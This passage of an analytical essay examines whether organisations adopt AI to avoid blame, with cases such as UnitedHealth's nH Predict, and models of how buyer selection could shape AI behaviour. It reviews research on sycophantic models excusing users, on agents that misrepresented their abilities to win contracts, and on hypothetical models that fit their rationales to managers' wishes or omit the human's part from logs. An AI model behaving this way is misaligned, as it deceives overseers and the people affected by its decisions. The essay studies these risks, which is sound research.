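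An organisation might buy an unaccountable AI system without wanting protection from blame. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that when responsibility disappears, the cause is how people design the technology and the institution that uses it, rather than an inevitable effect of AI. But they warn that believing it is inevitable could be self-fulfilling. Officials who believe that no AI system can produce proper records have no reason to demand such records when they buy one.

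Schmitz and Bryson also point out that civil servants traditionally accept limits on their discretion and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. If that bargain still holds, officials have less to gain from AI than managers who have to defend their own judgment do.

### Who answers for a company's AI

Recent surveys suggest that buying AI exposes some executives to more blame. In a survey by the communications software company 8x8, 52% of technology leaders held the chief information officer (CIO) accountable for the errors of AI agents, even when others had control (Kervin, 2026, *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong*). In an IBM study of 2,000 senior technology executives, two-thirds of CIOs and chief technology officers said that others held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control (Davison, 2026, *AI control gap widens as enterprise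 deployment scales*).

Both companies sell technology to these executives, which may be easier if customers worry about losing control. But if the findings are right, a CIO who bought AI to escape blame would usually have miscalculated.

But the person who wants the system may not be the CIO. A sales director might push for an AI agent partly because the CIO will have to answer for its mistakes. The agent then protects the sales director (positive *s*) and exposes the CIO (negative *s*). Whether the company buys it depends on which of them has more say.

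In other organisations, nobody seems sure who is responsible when AI fails. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a Wharton business school study in which managers said it was unclear who should answer for AI failures. In a survey by the software company Asana, reported by Startups Magazine, 20% of workers blamed the end user when an AI agent failed, 18% blamed IT teams and 9% blamed the agent's creator. Another 39% said nobody was responsible or they did not know who was. This confusion might protect a manager after a failure, but it is hard for an organisation to count on it when deciding whether to buy an AI system.

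An experiment with managers comes closer to testing whether protection makes AI more attractive. According to SUCCESS, a business magazine, the researchers asked 1,261 managers, directors and executives to review documents containing deliberate errors. They told some that the writer was an unnamed AI tool, others that it was a human colleague called Alex, and the rest that it was an AI team member called Alex-3. They counted 813 of the responses as reliable.

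Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, report that describing the AI as an employee reduced individuals' accountability for errors by 9 percentage points and raised the AI's by 8. The description did not make managers keener to adopt AI, according to Fortune (2026), although it should have if they wanted AI for this kind of protection. Managers who read about an AI employee trusted it less and worried more that AI would replace them.

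This is only weak evidence against the idea that organisations adopt AI for protection from blame. The fear of being replaced may have hidden any appeal the protection had. The differences across the full sample were also small, as SUCCESS notes, and managers were reporting their intentions rather than spending a budget.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-documented dispute involves the American health insurer UnitedHealth. It sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days of care a patient will need, by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database.

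In November 2023 patients' families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

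The lawsuit's best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that this is the share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed. The complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, patients appealed about 20 of every 10,000 denials and won about 18. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. It could still be high enough to have harmed many people who never appealed.

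UnitedHealth's defence is that people made the decisions. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" for planning. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who decide whether the insurance covers the care. A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, had also told Becker's that the company did not use the tool to make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

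A doctor could sign every refusal and still have little freedom to disagree with the algorithm. Potter reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, following the projection protected employees well from their superiors, whether or not it helped the company's reputation.

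The available evidence suggests that UnitedHealth's own motive was mainly financial. A Senate subcommittee reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Blumenthal (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wrote to UnitedHealth that denials for some kinds of post-hospital care had risen while the insurers were investing heavily in predictive technology. The insurers denied that the technology made the final decisions. In another letter, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that the documents indicated that insurers had looked for ways to refuse more of this expensive care.

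The timing does not prove that nH Predict caused the extra refusals. The subcommittee found very high denial rates at nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. But the federal court hearing the lawsuit accepted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict at the last two, so something else must explain the refusals there.

UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth also fits a cost motive better than a blame motive. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's services in July 2019 and bought the company in May 2020, for roughly $2.5 billion according to Potter. Respondents to a Dutch survey blamed an organisation less for an outside developer's algorithm than for its own. If that holds more widely, a company that mainly wanted someone else to blame would have had reason not to buy naviHealth.

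The court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents on the savings it expected from naviHealth and on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. The company had until 29 April to hand over tens of thousands of documents, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (2026). At a hearing on 1 September, the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its formal answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

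### Air fares and welfare debts

Lufthansa used the opposite defence in 2017, when it blamed its booking system for its higher fares. Feier and colleagues recount that the system had supposedly responded to a spike in demand. Germany's cartel office investigated and reported in 2018 that fares had risen by an average of 25–30%. It decided not to open formal proceedings because easyJet had entered the market and prices had fallen again.

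But the cartel office rejected the excuse. It found that airlines set the parameters of their pricing software for each flight and actively manage them, so people had never really left the decision to the software. There is no sign that Lufthansa acquired the software to have an excuse. Airlines had used automated pricing for decades because it increased their revenue.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly an automated system can go wrong when its purpose is to save money. From 2015 to 2019, the government used annual tax records to check what welfare recipients had earned each fortnight. When it lacked better information, it spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while they were claiming benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless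 the person could prove the calculation wrong.

The royal commission that investigated Robodebt concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It traced the scheme to a search for budget savings, and found that the proposal to Cabinet had left out official advice that the plan would need a change in the law. Ministers and officials avoided scrutiny by withholding information, which did not depend on automation. Robodebt also used simple arithmetic, not AI. It shifted the burden of officials' errors onto the people least able to correct them, but the commission did not find that anyone had automated the process for that reason.

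### Layoffs attributed to AI

Employers can also cite AI as the reason for decisions that no AI system made. Employers gave AI as a reason for about 55,000 job cuts in the United States in 2025, less than 5% of all the cuts they announced, according to the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That October, Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts and stressed how quickly AI was changing business. A few days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the reason was the company's culture and that AI had not really driven the cuts, at least not yet.

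In January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics suggested that some companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as good news by attributing them to AI. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is adopting new technology than that it hired too many people. Companies that do this are trying to win credit at least as much as to avoid blame. The practice also does little to explain why companies buy AI, since a company that uses very little of it can still attribute layoffs to it.

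### The Minab school strike

During the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The American military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

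Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Without official findings, nobody outside the investigation can say how much the AI contributed. The military's reason for using Maven is clearer, because the system helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. No public evidence suggests that the military also wanted a system it could blame.

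### Two opposite defences

Lufthansa said in effect that the algorithm had decided, while UnitedHealth says that a human did. Each company chose the answer that best met the complaint against it. Passengers suspected Lufthansa of greed, and people find it harder to attribute a bad motive to a machine. UnitedHealth had told customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims, so blaming the algorithm would have amounted to admitting that it had broken that promise.

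Companies that sell AI usually have reason to blame people rather than the AI. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, cite a news report that an AI coding tool had caused two outages at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon, which sells such tools, attributed both to user error.

Organisations that bought AI for protection from blame would not all favour the same kind of system, because the two defences call for different products. A company that expects to blame the algorithm would want a system that looks independent and difficult to alter. A company that expects to say a human decided would want a system that appears only to give advice, with an employee's signature on every decision. That employee could then become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

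Killoran and Park argue that complaints about AI are worth studying even though an AI system cannot be morally responsible. For example, if people say that they had to follow a system, the organisation may have taken too much authority away from its staff. Such testimony from naviHealth's coordinators and doctors would be more informative than the company's statement that humans made the decisions.

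### Cost, speed and the motive of blame

Each of these organisations had an ordinary reason to automate. Robodebt was meant to save money, and nH Predict apparently was too, while Lufthansa's software raised revenue and Maven made the military faster. Other buyers want greater accuracy or do not want to fall behind their competitors. Each of these motives can explain a purchase without blame avoidance.

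But protection from blame may help make the savings possible. An insurer that wants to refuse more care needs reasons that patients, doctors and regulators will find hard to dispute, and an estimate based on six million patients looks more objective than an instruction to cut costs. Rubel and colleagues' idea of agency laundering fits this well. If the savings depend partly on protection, it is more useful to ask how much less the insurer would have paid for a system that refused the same amount of care but gave no justification than to ask which of the two it wanted.

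### What would reveal the motive

Procurement records could help to show whether organisations choose AI systems for protection from blame. A buyer might give extra points to systems that keep detailed logs, but this alone would prove little, because logs also help an organisation to find and fix errors. The evidence would be much stronger if a buyer rejected a system it knew was more accurate and no more expensive, and chose another because its decisions would be easier to defend.

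Researchers could also study whether organisations adopt AI after scandals. They might compare child protection agencies that had recently faced public anger over a child's death with similar agencies that had not. If the first group bought more risk-scoring systems, they might be seeking protection from blame or trying to prevent another death. To distinguish these motives, the researchers would need to check whether adoption depended on the amount of publicity rather than the number of deaths, and whether the agencies chose systems for their documentation or for their accuracy.

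A cleaner test would be an experiment in which researchers offered purchasing managers pairs of systems that differed in error rate and in how well they protected the buyer. The researchers could then use the purchase condition to estimate *s* from the managers' choices. If a manager would accept an error rate of at most 6% instead of 5% in return for protection, *s* would be 1 − 5/6, or about 17%. The researchers could offer the same choices to owners who run their own companies. If the owners accepted as many extra errors as the hired managers did, fear of a superior could not be the explanation, although fear of lawsuits or bad publicity still could.

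Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind on purchases of AI. The documents the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce may be the nearest thing to suitable procurement records, but the plaintiffs sought them as evidence about savings and medical judgment. A manager who bought a system for protection from blame would also have good reason not to say so in writing.

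## How buyers' choices could change the behaviour of AI models

When a hospital buys a diagnostic system for its paper trail, the developer gains a customer but the system stays the same. Such purchases can change how AI models behave only if later products keep some feature of the successful one, and if people copy that feature more often than the alternatives. This could happen in several ways, which differ in speed and in who controls them.

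### Five routes from buyer to model

| Route | What varies | What carries over | Speed | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a vendor | Rival products | Revenue, users and features that rivals imitate | One contract at a time, often years | Whoever approves the purchase |
| Renewing a contract | Products the buyer has already used | The same | One contract at a time | Managers who have used the product |
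| Configuring the model | Instructions and settings | The text of the instructions | Hours or days | The deployer, within the developer's limits |
| Giving feedback used in training | Answers to the same request | Tendencies in the trained model | One training run at a time, often months | Users who rate answers, and the developer |
| Anticipating demand | Plans for the next model | Written specifications and training methods | One release | The developer |

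Developers often train a new model from an earlier one and reuse its data and design, as *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out. Models with high scores also attract more use, so developers build more new models from them.

A buyer renewing a contract has experience with the system that a first-time buyer lacks. Few managers could tell from a sales demonstration which of two systems would protect them from blame after a wrongful refusal, but a manager who has been through an audit with one of them has some idea. That manager may renew because the system has never caused trouble, without thinking about blame. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that Darwin called the equivalent in farming "unconscious selection". Breeders who merely favoured some animals over others could change a breed without planning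 to.

Configuring a model is much faster. Deployers can write a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. An insurer could tell its model to give a single recommendation and never mention the company's cost target. If the insurer's lawyers liked the results, another department could use the same prompt that afternoon. The underlying model would not change, so the insurer's choice would not affect other customers unless they copied the prompt or the developer learned from it.

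Developers limit what customers can configure. Ao and Wu (2026) note in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that OpenAI and Anthropic combine fixed rules with behaviour that customers can adjust, while Google lets customers vary filters for harassment and some other content. Customers can presumably adjust how firmly a model words a loan recommendation.

Feedback can change the model for every customer. When developers train a model on people's ratings, it becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers people rated highly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes both this training and people's preference for some commercial models over others as ways humans select among AI systems. Users usually rate an answer within moments, long before anyone knows whether the decision based on it was a mistake. Their ratings can therefore favour answers that feel safe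 to act on, but are a poor guide to which answers would protect them in an inquiry. Business customers' feedback won't shape the model in this way if the developer promises not to train on their data.

Developers can also respond to demand before customers choose a product. If hospital directors keep asking a sales team for "decisions we can defend", the team can pass the request to the people who write the next model's specification. This is planning rather than selection, since no product has to lose customers first. Developers have the most control here, because a developer that foresees the demand can decide not to meet it.

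### What a protective model would look like

At least five traits in an AI model could protect a manager from blame. Each would show up in the model's outputs and is sometimes useful for other reasons.

| Trait | How it would appear in outputs | When it is useful anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Firm recommendations | One option, with no mention of uncertainty even in borderline cases | The evidence is strong and the user has little time |
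| A defensible written record | A dated rationale citing company policy for every decision | Auditors use the records to find mistakes |
| Reasons that match what the manager wanted | The reasons change with the manager's stated preference, though the facts of the case do not | The preference reflects a legitimate policy |
| Silence about the human's part | The log omits that the manager set the cut-off or rejected an earlier answer | The human's part was trivial |
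| Few escalations | The model settles doubtful cases instead of passing them to a person | The model judges such cases better than the person would |

Researchers could test for most of these traits by changing one detail at a time. For example, they could give a model the same 100 loan applications twice, once with a note that the branch manager wants to lend less and once with a note that the manager wants to lend more. If the model calls an applicant's income "unstable" in one set and "adequate" in the other, it is fitting its reasons to what the manager wants.

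The traits do not protect everyone equally. An escalation hands the decision to a named employee and records the system's uncertainty, so that employee may prefer a model that rarely escalates. But a company in UnitedHealth's position, which defends itself by saying that doctors make the decisions, needs the model to pass cases to them. The company and its doctors could therefore disagree about how often the model should escalate.

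Accurate AI systems protect nearly everyone from blame, because a decision that turns out well seldom needs a defence. Good records usually help too. An honest log protects a manager who acted sensibly and exposes one who ignored a warning, whereas a log that serves only to protect people makes both look sensible. Selecting for honest logs would cause no problem, but the two kinds can look much the same until something goes wrong, so a buyer who asks for "full documentation" may get either.

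### A worked example of renewal

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much renewal rates alone could change market shares. Suppose protective models have 10% of a market and candid ones have 90%. In each round, 90% of customers with a protective model renew, compared with 80% of those with a candid one. The customers who leave then choose new suppliers, dividing between the two kinds of model in the same proportions as the customers who renewed.

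Of every 100 customers, 9 stay with a protective model and 72 with a candid one. Protective models now have 9 of the 81 remaining customers, or 11.1%, and get the same proportion of those who left. In general, a share *p* becomes

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*)).

Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of protective to candid customers by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The protective share is about 27% after ten rounds and 54% after twenty.

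The result depends heavily on the gap between the two renewal rates. If protective models made three more errors per 100 decisions, and each extra error lowered their renewal rate by four percentage points, the rate would fall from 90% to 78% and they would start to lose market share. Liability could have a similar effect. If court judgments led one in eight of the customers who would have renewed a protective model to drop it, the rate would fall from 90% to about 79%.

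| Renewal rate of protective models | Share after 10 rounds | Share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 54% |
| 82% | 12% | 15% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 78% | 8% | 6% |

However, errors reduce renewals only if the buyer notices them and cares about them. If patients appeal as rarely as the complaint against UnitedHealth alleges, whoever renews the contract never learns of most mistakes.

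Selection through renewal is also slow. With annual contracts, twenty rounds would take twenty years, and developers would replace their models many times before then. Protective models would need about 19 rounds to reach half the market from a 10% share, and about 39 from a 1% share. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) warns that selection among AI systems in general can take many human generations if the favoured type starts out rare or has only a small advantage.

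The calculation assumes that developers of candid models do nothing while they lose customers. But they might copy the protective features in their next release, and the whole market could then become protective within a year or two, with hardly any change in market shares. Imitation, configuration and feedback are therefore likely to matter more than renewal.

### A market for arithmetic

Selection can change the behaviour of AI agents in ways that nobody asked for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents an arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts.

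Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the cost market, agents paid no fine for wrong answers but paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

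Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the accuracy market and fell from 37% to 10% in the cost market. No rule rewarded wrong answers, but working through a problem takes words. The agents that survived in the cost market therefore wrote little and usually got the answer wrong. By the end, their prompts included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents could not have planned this, because the researchers never told them the rules or how well they had done.

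In a control version, two randomly chosen agents left in each round. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although the change was not statistically significant. The language model that reworded the prompts may have tended to ask for more careful work, which would explain part of the rise in the accuracy market but not the fall in the cost market.

The cost market suggests how favouring systems that protect people from blame could do harm even if no buyer wanted bad decisions. Accuracy could fall if managers keep systems that rarely express doubt and the systems that do express doubt are the ones that catch errors.

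But the selection was much harsher than in most real markets. An agent at the starting averages lost more than 200 units a round in either market and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Real buyers also care somewhat about accuracy, which the cost market ignored. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that poor performers are less likely to succeed where someone checks their work. The risk is greater for decisions that nobody checks, such as many loan refusals.

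Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues that is closer to procurement. Agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. They began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result.

### Users who copy each other

A trait can also spread when users imitate one another. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three language models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The models wrote strategies for games in which each player gains by taking more than their share but everyone loses if too many do so. After each set of games, every user compared their payoff with a random peer's, and was more likely to copy the peer's model and instruction if the peer had earned more.

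The pressure to copy success was mild, but it had a large effect over 2,000 generations. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, and even the largest possible gap raised the chance of copying only from 50% to 73%. In groups of 64, only 9% to 19% of users still asked for collective behaviour at the end, depending on the game, and total payoffs were 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, 18% to 56% of users asked for collective behaviour, and total payoffs were 57% to 91% on the same scale.

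Blame protection could spread in a similar way, because a manager gains from a protective system while patients or loan applicants suffer much of the harm. But the simulated users could see exactly how well their peers were doing, whereas a hospital director rarely learns how well another hospital's software protected its managers. Willis and colleagues also left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. They present their results as a sign of possible risks, not as a forecast.

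### How good behaviour can lose its customers

A desirable trait can die out even if people value it. Ao and Wu show this in a mathematical model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats. Some people in the model are selfish. Others, called conditional cooperators, will cooperate if they expect the other side to. Everyone chooses either an unconstrained AI or a "moral AI" that cannot cheat, and the other side can see which one they chose.

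In Ao and Wu's numerical illustration, someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. Conditional cooperators place an extra value of 3 on mutual cooperation, but this does not add to their earnings. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. With the moral AI available, some cooperation is possible once they make up more than a sixth.

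Suppose conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population. According to the model's formulas, 70% of them choose the moral AI. These users earn an average of 1.2, while selfish people earn 2.12 because they can cheat anyone who has visibly given up the option of cheating. The model assumes that types who earn more become more common over time, so the conditional cooperators decline until they make up a sixth of the population, at which point nobody wants the moral AI.

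Candid models could face a similar problem. A hospital whose model records every doubt creates evidence for anyone who sues it, which a rival can avoid by using a less candid model. Candid models might then lose customers, even if many of those customers would prefer candour in principle.

Ao and Wu also find a possible remedy, which is to let people refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI. Everyone might then adopt the moral AI, though worse outcomes remain possible. Insurers that refused to cover hospitals without complete logs might protect candour similarly. The comparison is loose, though, because in the model people's preferences evolve while the two AI systems stay the same, and Ao and Wu say that they do not model delegation as making it psychologically easier to act immorally.

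### The dispute over whether AI evolves

Researchers disagree about whether it is useful to describe AI development as evolution. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between developers already meets the conditions for natural selection. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he predicted that companies and governments would adopt the most effective AI agents, and that these would tend to deceive, seek power and "follow weak moral constraints".

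Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but think it more closely resembles animal breeding. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures because nobody is in charge of it. Breeders control which animals reproduce, and have produced many gentle, obedient dogs. Developers likewise decide which models to build and release. They also borrow ideas from competitors and make large changes at once, so AI models do not form separate lines of descent as most animals do.

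If this is right, it is a good reason to doubt that market competition will make AI models selfish. It is much less reassuring about blame, because breeding produces whatever the breeder wants, and the people choosing AI systems may want to be protected from blame. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

They also argue that competition can make a technology safer, as it did with aviation. Airlines that neglected safety risked their reputations, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But an airline's passengers are both its customers and the people at risk, so they can switch airlines after a crash. When an insurer buys a model to assess claims, the people at risk are patients, who did not choose the model and may never know that it made a mistake.

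The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They fear that AI could move from the first to the second. They also point out that selection continues after a model leaves its developer. Even if developers select for obedience, online platforms may then select for whatever keeps users engaged or gets past filters.

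Boudry accepts this last point in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, but says that people are still breeding AI for their own purposes, much as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI could escape human control. The argument about blame requires only that customers can select for harmful traits, which both sides accept.

Boudry adds that many buyers with different tastes should pull AI in different directions, as dog breeders did with dogs. This may also be true of blame protection, since Lufthansa and UnitedHealth defended themselves in opposite ways. Buyers would pull more uniformly towards traits that suit almost any manager, such as silence about the manager's own part.

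Researchers also disagree about what people can see when they select AI systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to test for. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a farmer soon finds out how much milk a cow gives, while a bank never learns whether the loan applicants it refused would have repaid. Similarly, a buyer who sees only a well-written explanation cannot easily tell whether it is true.

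Boudry also quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. This counts against the idea that a model will develop a drive to preserve itself, but blame protection could spread without such a drive, just because developers kept a training method that customers liked.

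### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested whether selection favours AI models that protect people from blame. Pilgrim and colleagues selected agents for accuracy or low cost, and Willis and colleagues selected them for payoffs in games. The wider debate about AI evolution has mostly concerned selfishness and loss of control.

Researchers could run such a test by adapting the arithmetic market so that agents recommend whether to approve loans and write a short rationale for each. When a decision turned out badly, people would read the file and say how much they blamed the manager. In one market, agents would lose money according to how much the manager was blamed, and in another according to their own errors. A control group would again lose agents at random. If the blame market ended up with less accurate agents and more of the protective traits than the error market,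 this would show that selection for blame protection is at least possible. A further market that charged agents for both blame and errors would show how large the penalty for errors has to be to prevent this.

Researchers would need evidence from commercial models to find out whether buyers' choices are already having this effect. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to measure how far an AI system can evolve, so that they know when to intervene. Researchers could also measure protection from blame, by giving successive releases of each developer's models the same difficult cases and counting the protective traits. An increase alone would not show that buyers' choices were responsible, because developers might have made recommendations firmer as their models became more accurate. The evidence would be stronger if the models gave more confident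 recommendations in cases they still got wrong, or left the manager's part out of the log more often, and if these changes were largest in products for organisations that face frequent complaints and lawsuits.

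## AI models that excuse their users or accept fault for them

A model can protect its user from blame through its ordinary replies, even if nobody bought it for that purpose. Suppose an accountant on a tight deadline gives a model last year's exchange rate by mistake, and later finds that the report they wrote together is wrong. The model might reply that anyone could have made that mistake under such a deadline. This may ease the accountant's guilt, but it won't persuade a manager to excuse the mistake. If the model instead apologises for not checking the rate, and the accountant forwards that reply, the manager may decide that the software was at fault.

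Researchers know much more about models that excuse their users than about models that take the blame for them. Excusing the user is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or candour.

### Telling users they did nothing wrong

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models were 49% more likely than people to endorse something a user had done or was thinking of doing.

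Cheng and colleagues tested AI models on 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had condemned the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, one of which came from a user who was considering copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

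The Reddit figure is hard to interpret because the researchers used only posts where readers had voted against the poster. Any disagreement with the readers therefore counted as siding with the poster, even if the model would have said the same about a stranger. To address this, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from the same forum, first as a story about an unnamed narrator and then as a message from the user, and compared each model's responses to the two versions.

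When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it often dropped that verdict once the narrator was the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 27.7% of those cases and Llama 3.3 in 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were rare. This is better evidence that models are more lenient towards the person they are talking to, but it probably overstates the effect. The researchers asked the models to comment on the narrator's actions, but when the narrator was the user they sent the message without any request, so a model may have given no verdict only because it wasn't asked for one.

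Most models withheld even more criticism when given information that the user felt lonely or distressed. They often gave no opinion rather than openly approving. An employee who has just made an expensive mistake is likely to be upset, so they may be especially likely to get a gentle answer.

However, users can't get a model to clear them simply by saying they did nothing wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 dilemmas from the forum and gave them to four models. Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often made the models more likely to blame the user. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits.

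The models' verdicts depended most on how the researchers asked for them. A model gave the same verdict in all three formats tested, one of which asked for the explanation before the verdict, only 35.7% of the time. Whoever writes a model's instructions may therefore have more influence over whether it excuses someone than the person who wants to be excused.

### What excuses do to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed for a quarrel, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

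People who received an endorsement felt more certain they were in the right, by 25% for real quarrels and by 43% and 62% for imagined ones. They were also less willing to apologise or try to put things right, by 10% for real quarrels and by 21% and 28% for imagined ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who received an endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism.

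This fits the idea that a model can protect people from feeling guilty, although the researchers measured how right people felt, not how guilty. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so they can't show whether endorsement made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing.

An excuse seems to work about as well whether it comes from an AI or a person. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The endorsement had much the same effect either way, even though participants trusted the supposed human more. But AI makes excuses easier to get, since a chatbot is always available and endorses people more often than other people do.

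Participants rated replies that endorsed them 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and said they were 13% more likely to go back to the endorsing model with similar questions.

### How ratings reward excuses

Preferences like these can change a model when developers train it on users' ratings. In training, each reply gets a score that usually combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

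A developer can end up rewarding flattery just by giving more weight to user ratings. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.8. If user ratings have a weight of *w* in the total, the candid reply scores 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* and the flattering one scores 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w*. The flattering reply scores higher once *w* is above 0.4.

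In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

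Before the release, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company followed the users' response and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

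In this case, users' ratings helped to change a model for everyone, which is one way selection could favour protective models. The case also shows that a developer can reverse such a change within days if it notices. OpenAI noticed because the change was large and obvious. A model that became only slightly more likely to excuse its users might have stayed in place.

### Whether users want still more flattery

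*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that users did not want more sycophancy than they already get. About 1,500 Americans each completed ten tasks from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or deciding how much to share with a stranger. They first indicated which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot.

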